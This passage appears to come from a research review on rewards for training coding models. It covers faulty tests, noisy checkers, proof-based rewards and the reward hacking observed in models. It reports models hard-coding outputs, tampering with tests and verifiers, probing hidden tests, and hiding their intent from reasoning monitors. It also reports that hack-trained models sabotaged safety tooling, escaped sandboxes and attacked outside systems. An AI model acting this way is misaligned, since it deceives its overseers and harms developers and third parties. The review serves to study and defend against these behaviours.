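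Training sets need their own audits because they draw on different projects from benchmarks and go through different filters, so they may not be equally flawed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a training set built in the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models judged every assertion (a single check within a test) that a fix had to satisfy. If either model flagged an assertion because it might reject a correct fix, the models wrote alternative fixes that followed the issue and ran the tests on them. The assertion counted as faulty only if it rejected one of these fixes and the model that wrote that fix still judged the fix reasonable.

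Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had tests that rejected a correct fix. Two of the researchers examined 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that neither the issue nor the code specified what the assertion required. The true rate may therefore be lower than 55%, but it is unlikely to be small. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the descriptions of some faulty tasks, the starting model solved each task in an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts. For one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successful attempts from zero to seven.

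In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers who treat a zero pass rate as a sign of difficulty are therefore often mistaking a faulty test for a hard task.

### Tests that accept wrong fixes

Zhang and colleagues also checked 1,854 distinct patches that had passed their tests. They counted a patch as wrong only if both models judged it incorrect and running an example showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this standard, 26.1% were false positives. The models did not both judge another 37.3% correct. When the two researchers checked 15 of the false positives, one judged 10 of the patches wrong and the other judged 12 wrong.

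*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found lower rates in two other training sets. The patches came from recorded attempts that developers had kept because they passed the tests. Rajan ran each patch and the reference fix on cases described in the issue. Of 873 patches from the SWE-smith collection, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, but many of the differences were harmless. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, and a comparison with a second model gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%. In R2E-Gym, 5.4% of 485 patches were judged wrong. No person reviewed these verdicts. The audits used patches from different models and different definitions of a wrong fix, so the gap between 26% and 5–7% may not mean that the tests in these two sets are better.

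Rajan also asked language models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The models were asked for such patches, so these rates don't measure how often a policy would produce them in ordinary training.

Tests added to reject wrong programs can also reject correct ones. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference fix. Running each new test on a known correct program catches such failures, but doesn't show whether the test rejects other correct solutions.

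### Training on audited tasks

Zhang and colleagues measured how these errors affect training. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on sets of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, with three runs per set. For the audited set, they removed or repaired faulty tasks and kept the original mix of difficulty. For another set, they replaced the original tasks that the model never solved with tasks that it sometimes solved. The table shows the share of issues solved at the first attempt on 397 SWE-bench Verified tasks and on the repaired SWE-bench Pro.

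| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original, never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited | 62.6 | 56.2 |
| Audited, with tests against false positives | 62.6 | 57.3 |

Training on the audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Scores from individual runs overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run had a higher average across the two than every original run. Replacing only the tasks the model never solved did not bring the same gain. Faulty tasks that it never solved had almost no effect on training, because the rewards in a group were nearly always all 0. Faulty tasks that it sometimes solved supplied 19.5% of the groups that produced an update, and a filter based on pass rates does not remove them.

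One such task asks for a warning that a feature of the pandas library is being phased out. The issue doesn't give the wording, but the hidden test requires the exact sentence the pandas developers used. In one group of eight programs, all added a warning, and the two that passed had reproduced the original sentence. Four others failed only because their wording differed. The update therefore rewarded programs for matching the original text, which a model might do from memory, rather than for fixing the issue.

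The tests added to catch false positives made no detectable difference to the benchmark scores. This is only weak evidence that false positives are harmless, because the new tests covered 143 of the 512 tasks and caught just a quarter of the false positives in a sample. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches might not score higher.

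### How much random error training can bear

Experiments with artificial errors can vary the error rate while keeping everything else fixed, which audits can't do. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group, swapping every pass and failure. They then scored the trained models with the unaltered tests. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average share of tests passed stayed within one percentage point of the error-free result of 89.0%. At 30% the loss was about two points, and from 40% it was much larger. The uncertainty is wider than these differences. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and the validation set has only 90 problems.

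Reversing every result in a group turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*)*A*. At 30%, the average still has the correct sign and 40% of its original size. Errors in individual programs are different because they change the ranking within a group. Reversing the results of 10% of programs lowered the best score from 90.0% to 86.4%, compared with 89.1% when 10% of groups were reversed, although the 86.4% figure comes from two runs.

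Plesner and colleagues also tried unequal rates of false positives and false negatives, but their design cannot show which is worse. Applying either error alone to a whole group gives every program in it the same result, a failure for false negatives or a pass for false positives. The rewards are then all equal, so the group produces no update.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares false negatives with false positives by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems with a noisy checker that could misjudge individual programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model learned when *J* was above zero, did not learn when it was zero and collapsed when it was negative. With *J* at 0.3, pass@1 was 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% when there were no errors.

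GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of this gap. Tests that accept 30% of correct programs and no wrong ones have a *J* of 0.3, as do tests that accept every correct program and 70% of wrong ones. Before the division, correct programs earn 0.3 more than wrong ones on average with either set of tests. On a problem that the policy solves 20% of the time, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.24 with the strict tests and 0.43 with the lenient ones. The division therefore raises the difference to 1.26 with the strict tests but only to 0.70 with the lenient ones. In groups of eight the contrast is smaller, because 61% of groups under the strict tests contain no rewarded program. On problems that the policy usually solves, the lenient tests give the larger difference.

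### Errors that repeat

A policy can learn to exploit a checker's errors if they are consistent, but not if they are random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on simple arithmetic tasks. Gupta and Joshi report that when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When it accepted answers that began with "Certainly", pass@1 stalled at 64.3%. Consistent false negatives mainly delayed learning. False positives can therefore do more damage, but only if the policy produces the wrongly accepted answers often enough for training to reinforce them. The checker's overall error rate doesn't show whether the policy will do so.

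False positives in real test suites also repeat, though they are rarely as easy to trigger as those set off by a single word. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small model on 250 MBPP problems with two rewards. One used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 extra tests per problem from EvalPlus. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

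The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the version trained with the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher on unseen problems. The upper confidence limit for that gap was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance. Of 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, about 48% were actually wrong. The rest included correct programs that faulty extra tests had rejected and programs that failed because of invalid inputs or time limits.

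The wrong programs were concentrated in a few problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and flagged problems where some of the programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on flagged problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. This check takes little compute, and a developer could use it to decide which problems need better tests.

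In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed, and was therefore reinforced, failed the extra tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes. The original tests therefore seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the model to make them more often. Two other small models gave similar results, but all three had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained briefly on short problems. A more capable model trained for longer has more opportunity to find weaknesses in its tests and learn to exploit them.

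## Observations of models that exploit their tests

In Zhang's short training runs, weak tests rewarded mistakes that the small models were already making. Larger models also pass tests without attempting the problem. Some researchers study this by giving released models tasks that allow cheating and counting how often they cheat. The counts measure how common the behaviour is, but not what caused it. Others train a model on flawed tasks and compare it with the original model. This can identify a cause, but only under conditions chosen to make reward hacking likely.

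### Ways to pass without solving the problem

The simplest exploit is hard-coding, in which the program stores the expected outputs and returns them when it recognises a test input. For the two-largest-numbers problem, a table with four entries would pass all four tests and fail on almost every other list. The Agnostics model that printed "0" for partial credit had learned a cruder version that worked without the expected outputs.

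An agent that works inside a whole repository can also edit or delete the failing test, change the function that compares outputs, or end the program before the checks run, since some test runners treat a normal exit as a success. Adding more tests makes hard-coding harder but doesn't prevent these other exploits, because they interfere with the verifier itself.

Models often describe these plans openly in the reasoning they write before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) gives "Let's hack" as a typical phrase. Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces reasoning from OpenAI models in training, including a plan to make a verification function always return true.

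### How often released models cheat

Hacks are hard to count because somebody has to decide what qualifies as one. ImpossibleBench, which Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini published in October 2025, avoids most of this difficulty by using tests that contradict the specification, so any program that passes must have violated the specification. In the toy problem, this would mean changing the third test to expect `[5, 1]` from `[5, 5, 1]` while the problem still asks for repeated values to count separately. The edge-case program would then pass and the fast program would fail. This measure is fair only if the instructions make clear whether to follow the specification or the tests, since a programmer might reasonably assume that the specification was out of date.

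According to Rogero, more capable models cheated more on ImpossibleBench, except for the Claude models. A report from Cursor, which makes a code editor, found the same trend, but with GPT models as the exception. On a benchmark called SpecBench, however, more capable models hacked less.

Anthropic also tests models on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% for that model and 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. An instruction not to hack lowered these rates to 20.0% and 37.5% respectively. No honest attempt can succeed on such problems, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a model hacks on problems it can solve.

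The most recent rates cover a wider range of behaviour. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker runs 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table combines rates from both sources.

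| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is much too large to be this kind of noise.

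Gray Swan's (2026) rates don't measure test exploitation in programming specifically. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That counts as cheating, but the agent didn't tamper with a test. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. Its rates describe finished models, so they can't show whether a low score comes from cleaner training tasks, penalties or something else.

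*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that affects the evaluation. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also compared R1-Zero with its sibling DeepSeek-V3 and associates reinforcement learning with more hacking, but one pair of models isn't enough to identify which part of the training made the difference. Some models that didn't hack on the standard tasks did on harder versions, so a rate of 0% may depend on the tasks being easy enough.

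How often a model hacks can depend as much on the task as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45.0% of Anthropic's impossible problems, but it attempted to hack about 80% of the time on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. Rogero takes the 80% figure from METR, which tests frontier models.

### Instructions and examples

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in its scoring code, yet disavowed such strategies when asked about them. A model that can say what the user wants may therefore still cheat. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt:

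| Instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| No shortcuts, because the result will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

All five figures are multiples of five, which is consistent with about 20 attempts per prompt. If so, the best instructions prevented two hacks, and the worst result could be due to chance. None of the instructions came close to stopping the hacking. In Anthropic's later figures, instructions had a larger effect on Claude Mythos Preview, nearly halving its hacking rate on impossible problems.

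Instructions can also encourage cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built from six frontier models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect carried over to new problems with no record of teammates' work, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. The experiments changed what the agents read, not their parameters, so they don't show the effect of training.

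Cheating in ordinary use is harder to measure. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. A classifier labelled 45 of them as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and users may not notice an altered test. The complaints show that people report test tampering outside benchmarks, but not how often it happens.

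Some benchmark exploits produce correct code. In June 2026, Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. Rogero reports that the reviewing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of deriving one. Rewarding a retrieved patch, even if it works, would train the model to search for published answers, which won't help with a bug that nobody has fixed.

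### What a model learned besides the hacks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the side effects of rewarding hacks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, they gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic uses for real training, where it learned to cheat.

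The model also learned behaviour that the researchers had not trained. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to follow safety rules. In one sample of its reasoning, it planned to hide a goal of hacking Anthropic's servers behind a plausible lie about wanting to help people. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in thezvi's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, this behaviour began at the exact point where the model learned to hack.

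Further training on human preferences made the model behave well in conversation, but it remained misaligned in programming tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have missed this.

In some training runs, the researchers also told the model that hacking was allowed, an approach called inoculation prompting. This lowered the final misalignment by roughly 75–90%, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Study Ties ‘Reward Hacking’ to Broad Misalignment*, although the model still hacked more than 99% of the time. Strict warnings against hacking led to far more misalignment than permission did.

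The instruction probably changes what the reward reinforces. If the prompt forbids a hack that still receives a reward of 1, training reinforces disobedience as well as the hack. If the prompt permits the hack, the model can get the same reward without disobeying. Warning a model against a hack during training is therefore risky when the verifier still rewards the hack.

MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied hints, so their study doesn't show how soon a model would discover hacks without help. Golechha, Black and Bloom followed it up at the UK AI Security Institute and saw some of the effect outside Anthropic's production training, as they report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code and some of the trained models so others can check the result. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a related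 effect without reinforcement learning. A model trained on examples of minor hacks became more willing to use hacks that required serious harm and evading oversight.

### Training on eighty flawed environments

Anthropic next studied what would happen in a large training run if the developer made little effort to prevent hacking. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They call the model Hacker-Opus.

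Hacker-Opus learned to hack its training tasks. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, the instructions said that the internet connection was real and that no target outside the evaluation was in scope. The model attacked an outside system even after describing it as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader.

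Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations with no visible grader, or where no misbehaviour would earn a high reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence of self-preservation, sabotage of research, or attempts to gain reward beyond the current task. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discusses the study, the model refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

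This pattern differs from the 2025 result, in which the model sabotaged safety research and developed harmful goals. The two studies used different starting models and different training, so a developer can't tell from the contrast which outcome to expect. Both found that ordinary tests of behaviour can miss the problem. Hacker-Opus looked normal in most alignment evaluations, yet it joined in every simulation the researchers built of the recent unauthorised attacks.

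The researchers trained Hacker-Opus from a checkpoint that never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. But that checkpoint had gone through neither the hackable environments nor the large amount of reinforcement learning, so this comparison alone can't show which of them was responsible. A model trained for just as long on repaired environments would be a better control. The researchers tentatively conclude that hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents.

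Work on other models also suggests that some learn to seek the grader's approval. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Rogero summarises an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research fine-tuned o3 on statements about what users, developers and the grading program preferred. When these preferences conflicted, o3 favoured the grader, more strongly at later stages of its training.

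### Penalties when some hacks escape

An obvious response is to detect hacks and give them a negative reward. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability *p*, and a hack always passes. A detector catches a hack with probability *d*, and a caught hack earns −*c* instead of 1. A hack then earns 1 − *d*(1 + *c*) on average, so an honest attempt earns more only if

*d*(1 + *c*) > 1 − *p*

If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, giving caught hacks a reward of 0 deters hacking only if the detector catches more than 90% of them. With a reward of −1, catching more than 45% is enough. Penalties therefore matter most on hard problems, where honest attempts rarely succeed.

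The calculation changes if some hacks are harder to detect than others. If the detector catches only one in ten hacks of a subtle kind, the penalty *c* has to exceed 8. Large penalties then make false alarms expensive. If the detector also flags a share *e* of honest attempts, the condition becomes

*c*(*d* − *e*) > (1 − *d*) − (1 − *e*)*p*

When *e* is 5%, the penalty for the subtle hack must exceed 16. If the detector flags honest attempts as often as it flags the subtle hack, no penalty is large enough.

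In a GRPO group of eight programs, five might be honest failures with a reward of 0, one an honest success with a reward of 1, one a hack that the detector misses, which also gets 1, and one a caught hack, which gets −1. The mean reward is then 0.125. Without division by the standard deviation, the caught hack gets an advantage of −1.125, so training suppresses it. The missed hack gets +0.875, the same as the honest success, so training reinforces it.

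The penalty itself can add to this, because most of the probability it removes goes to alternatives that are already likely, and on a hard problem a subtle hack may be more likely than a correct program.

OpenAI saw a version of this when it used a second language model to monitor a model's written reasoning. The monitor was effective at flagging misbehaviour in coding tasks. But when OpenAI penalised reasoning that mentioned hacking, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. Training on the detector's output can therefore lower *d* in the formula. For this reason, OpenAI advises developers against putting strong training pressure on the reasoning itself, so that it stays useful for monitoring.

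Penalising what a model does seems to work better than penalising what it writes in its reasoning. Rogero cites a report from Alibaba's Qwen Team in which monitoring and penalising specific patterns of activity reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

### Repairs, hidden tests and permission

Repairing the environment removes the reward for a hack, so no detector is needed. The pipeline in *Train What You Deploy* copies in the final checker after the model has finished, so the model gets no reward for editing tests. Repairs only stop the hacks that developers have found. When the Qwen Team blocked certain actions on GitHub, its agents tried other commands to get round the block. Qi and colleagues found hacking very hard to remove from large training runs, and expect removing it to get harder as models improve.

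Hidden tests can expose hard-coding, since a stored table of outputs fails on new inputs. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that lets agents hard-code answers or edit the test files, compared hidden tests with other ways of detecting hacks. A language model that judged the code was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. Hidden tests can still be useful in a reward. They can't distinguish a hack from an honest bug, but neither should earn credit for correctness. A penalty for hacking needs that distinction, because otherwise it would punish ordinary mistakes as cheating.

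The tests also have to stay hidden. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests.

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) plants exploits in coding tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one. A developer could use these tasks to estimate *d* for a detector, at least for the planted exploits, but the estimate might be too high for exploits that nobody had thought of.

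Giving a model permission to hack, as in the 2025 Anthropic study, limits the side effects of hacking but doesn't improve the code, because a model that hacks 99% of the time still isn't solving its problems. Researchers don't fully understand why permission works, and later work has found gaps in its protection. Anthropic uses it in Claude's training as a backstop for hacks that escape detection, while also trying to prevent and detect hacking.

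## Checking what a program means: proofs, execution traces and learned judges

A policy that never cheats can still earn a reward for a wrong program, because passing a finite set of tests doesn't prove that a program is correct. No algorithm can provide the ideal check, which would decide for every program whether it is correct on all inputs.

Henry Rice proved this in 1953. His theorem covers every property of what a program computes, apart from properties that all programs share or none have. The two-largest-numbers problem is enough to show why. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a function solves it. Take any program, here called `mystery`, and run it before a correct solution:

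```python
def top_two(xs):
    mystery()
    return sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:2]
```

If `mystery` finishes, this function is correct. If `mystery` runs forever, the function never returns an answer and is wrong. The checker's verdict would therefore show whether `mystery` finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem still allows a checker that is never wrong but sometimes reaches no verdict. Program verifiers are checkers of this kind. They accept a program only when they can prove it correct, and they need the programmer's help with the proof. Some researchers have instead kept the tests and added a reward for predicting what code does when it runs. Others have trained a second model to judge correctness.

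### Proofs and specifications

A program in a language such as Dafny consists of a specification of what the program must guarantee, an implementation that runs, and proof annotations that give the verifier hints. The verifier turns all three into logical statements called proof obligations and passes them to an automatic solver. Verus does the same for Rust and Nagini for Python. In Lean, the author controls the proof more directly and the software checks each step.

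The most common hint is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before a loop starts and after every pass. For the fast program, the invariant would be that `a` and `b` are the two largest numbers read so far. When the loop ends, the program has read every number, so `a` and `b` are the right answer. Without this hint, a verifier would probably reject the fast program even though it is correct.

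A proof covers every valid input, but it only shows that the program meets its specification. Here is a sorting method in Dafny, with a specification in the line that begins with `ensures`:

```dafny
method Sort(xs: seq<int>) returns (ys: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |ys| ==> ys[i] <= ys[j]
{
  ys := [];
}
```

The specification requires the output to be in ascending order. The program always returns an empty list, which contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order, so the verifier accepts it. The specification also has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

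```dafny
  ensures multiset(ys) == multiset(xs)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs. Comparing ordinary sets instead would accept `[1, 5]` as a result for `[5, 5, 1]`. Adding a condition on the length would still accept `[1, 1, 5]`.

### A training run that exploited weak specifications

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes a model that learned to exploit this kind of gap. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed the specification or told the verifier to skip the proof also received 0.

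The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581. Since some of this reward came from programs that only compiled, between 53% and 58% of the programs must have verified. But Tan read the outputs logged for five of the problems and found that many of the verified programs were very short. The specification for one problem, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model's program returned 0. The check for altered specifications could not catch this because the model had not changed the specification.

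In another problem, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan counts this as exploitation too. Calling the helper teaches the model little about programming, but the program is correct, so the reward was accurate. Five problems are also too few to estimate how much of the rise came from weak specifications.

Tan then had Claude Opus 4.5 rate a larger collection of 2,334 Dafny tasks for how faithful the specifications were, how much of the solution they gave away and how difficult the tasks were. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. The held-out reward on these tasks peaked at 0.247 and fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. The new tasks came from more sources and used a different answer format, so the lower scores don't measure the effect of weak specifications alone.

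A later version gave the model up to four attempts and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure. Success on attempt *t* earned a reward of 0.75^(*t* − 1), and tampering with the specification or the proof earned −0.5. The share of tasks verified rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The penalty deters tampering, but only the filtering addresses specifications that were too weak from the start.

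### Partial credit for proofs

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* reports much higher scores with a reward based on how much of the proof succeeds. The model works as an agent for up to 20 turns, in which it can run the verifier, read the errors and submit several versions. The specification is fixed. Before training starts, the researchers count the proof obligations of each kind that a task requires. If a task has *N* obligations of one kind and the verifier reports *e* failures, the program earns

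*r* = max(0, *N* − *e*) / *N*

for that kind. A weighted average over the kinds gives a score between 0 and 1. Because the counts are fixed in advance, a model can't raise its score by adding trivial obligations of its own.

The full reward combines this score with a bonus for a complete proof and penalties for cheating:

| Submission | Reward |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
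| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Obligation assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

An automatic audit compares the submitted specification with the original and searches for commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof, and the audit's result overrides the verifier's.

Partial credit can favour a trivial program over a real attempt. If the sorting task's only obligations are its two `ensures` lines, the empty-list program provably meets one of them and earns 0.5. An agent that makes a real attempt, earning 3 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, does better on average only if *p* is greater than one in six. The environment reduces this problem by keeping an agent's best submission, so an agent can submit the empty-list program first and then try to sort properly without losing the 0.5.

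The researchers trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. The model wrote both the code and its proof in one task, and only added proof annotations to correct code in the other. The table shows the share of held-out problems for which the model's solution passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Code and proof | Proof annotations only |
|---|---|---|
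| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Partial credit for proofs | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The binary run used the same environment, settings and number of steps. With partial credit, the model scored 22.5 points higher when it wrote everything, but only 1.5 points higher when it wrote just the annotations. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on these same held-out problems, which inflates every trained model's score but is unlikely to explain a 22.5-point gap. A second model, trained on annotations and then frozen, could also rewrite the proofs of the model that wrote the code. Without this second model, the partial-credit run reached 88.7%.

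The trained model's success rate at writing code and proof also rose on Verus programs, from 17.2% to 36.6%, although it had never trained on Rust or its verifier.

On SWE-Proof, which pairs real GitHub issues with Nagini specifications, the success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. The success rates reported for this training are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests a test set of about 32 problems, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. The proof also concerns a small Python model of the behaviour the issue requires, not the repository itself. When the agent had to fix the repository as well, the share of issues whose patches passed the project's hidden tests rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. That training also rewarded passing the tests, so the gain can't be attributed to the proof reward alone. Without the frozen helper, the share of fixed issues showed no clear upward trend.

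The audit would not have stopped the cowbell program, which genuinely met its original specification. A proof-based reward defines correctness by the specification instead of by tests, so someone still has to write a good specification.

### Testing the specification

Writing specifications by hand is slow. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, cite an estimate that specifying 50 beginner-level programs took two computer scientists about 220 hours. They trained models to write specifications for existing Dafny code, starting from examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. They report specifications that merely verify separately from those that are stronger than the reference.

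The specification `ensures true` requires nothing of the output, so it verifies for any method that has no other errors. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the specification itself. It runs the existing code on sample inputs, changes the outputs to wrong ones, and measures how many of these the specification rejects. A candidate has to verify before it can earn this part of the reward.

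For the sorting method, the input `[3, 1, 2]` should give `[1, 2, 3]`. Four wrong outputs might be `[]`, `[1, 2]`, `[1, 1, 3]` and `[3, 2, 1]`. A specification that requires ascending order alone rejects only the last one, so it scores 0.25. Also requiring the output to be a rearrangement of the input rejects all four and raises the score to 1.

On a benchmark unlike the training data, the output of a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way passed verification about 50% more often than that of a model trained only to imitate examples. Its specifications also ruled out about 26% more wrong results (both figures are relative increases, not percentage points).

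SpecRL measures how closely a specification describes the code, but the code may not do what the user wanted. Given the edge-case program, a model could earn full reward with a specification that says repeated values are dropped. With a trusted solution, a developer could use the same method to screen specifications before training. For example, a single wrong but non-negative answer to the cowbell problem would have shown that its specification was too weak.

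### Rewarding predictions about execution

A model may write faulty code because it can't work out what the code will do. *CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary training on test results improved a model's ability to infer the final values of variables by only about 4%.

CodeRL+, which has different authors from CodeRL, keeps the binary test reward and adds a second task. When one of the model's programs fails a test, the system records the last value each variable took. The model is later given the program and the input and has to predict those values. The reward for this task is the share it gets right.

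The edge-case program, written out in steps, would make a useful exercise:

```python
def top_two(xs):
    unique = set(xs)
    ranked = sorted(unique, reverse=True)
    result = ranked[:2]
    return result
```

For `[5, 5, 1]`, the correct values are `{1, 5}` for `unique` and `[5, 1]` for both `ranked` and `result`. A model that forgets that `set` removes repeated values would get these wrong, the same mistake that made the program fail, whereas the binary test reward only shows that something was wrong.

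Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 27,000 problems, and these exercises made up 40% of each batch once enough failed programs had accumulated. The table shows pass@1.

| Training | HumanEval | LeetCode | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 50.6 | 34.3 | 57.8 |
| GRPO on test results | 87.2 | 60.0 | 35.4 | 60.9 |
| CodeRL+ | 90.9 | 63.3 | 36.9 | 63.7 |

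The improvement over GRPO is modest but appears on all three benchmarks. On HumanEval, it amounts to six problems. Accuracy at predicting a program's output rose much more, from 66.0% to 85.0%. Choosing exercises from all sampled programs instead of only the failed ones gave worse results, as did asking about inputs and outputs but not intermediate variables.

The gains were larger with other training algorithms, but some of those comparisons had weak baselines. With PPO, for example, the model averaged 61.7 with CodeRL+ and 54.3 without it, but it had scored 57.8 before training, so part of the gain came from avoiding the drop that PPO alone caused.

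Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, teach execution first and code writing afterwards. In the first stage, the model predicts a program's output and answers up to ten questions about the steps on the way, such as which statement runs next, or what value and type a variable has. The reward is

*R* = 2 × (0.5 × *R*(output) + 0.5 × *R*(steps))

where *R*(output) is 1 for the correct output and 0 otherwise, and *R*(steps) is the share of questions answered correctly. In the second stage, the model writes programs for a pass-rate reward.

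Tang and colleagues used the same base model as Jiang and colleagues and averaged pass@1 over nine scores from four benchmark families:

| Training before the test-based stage | Average pass@1 |
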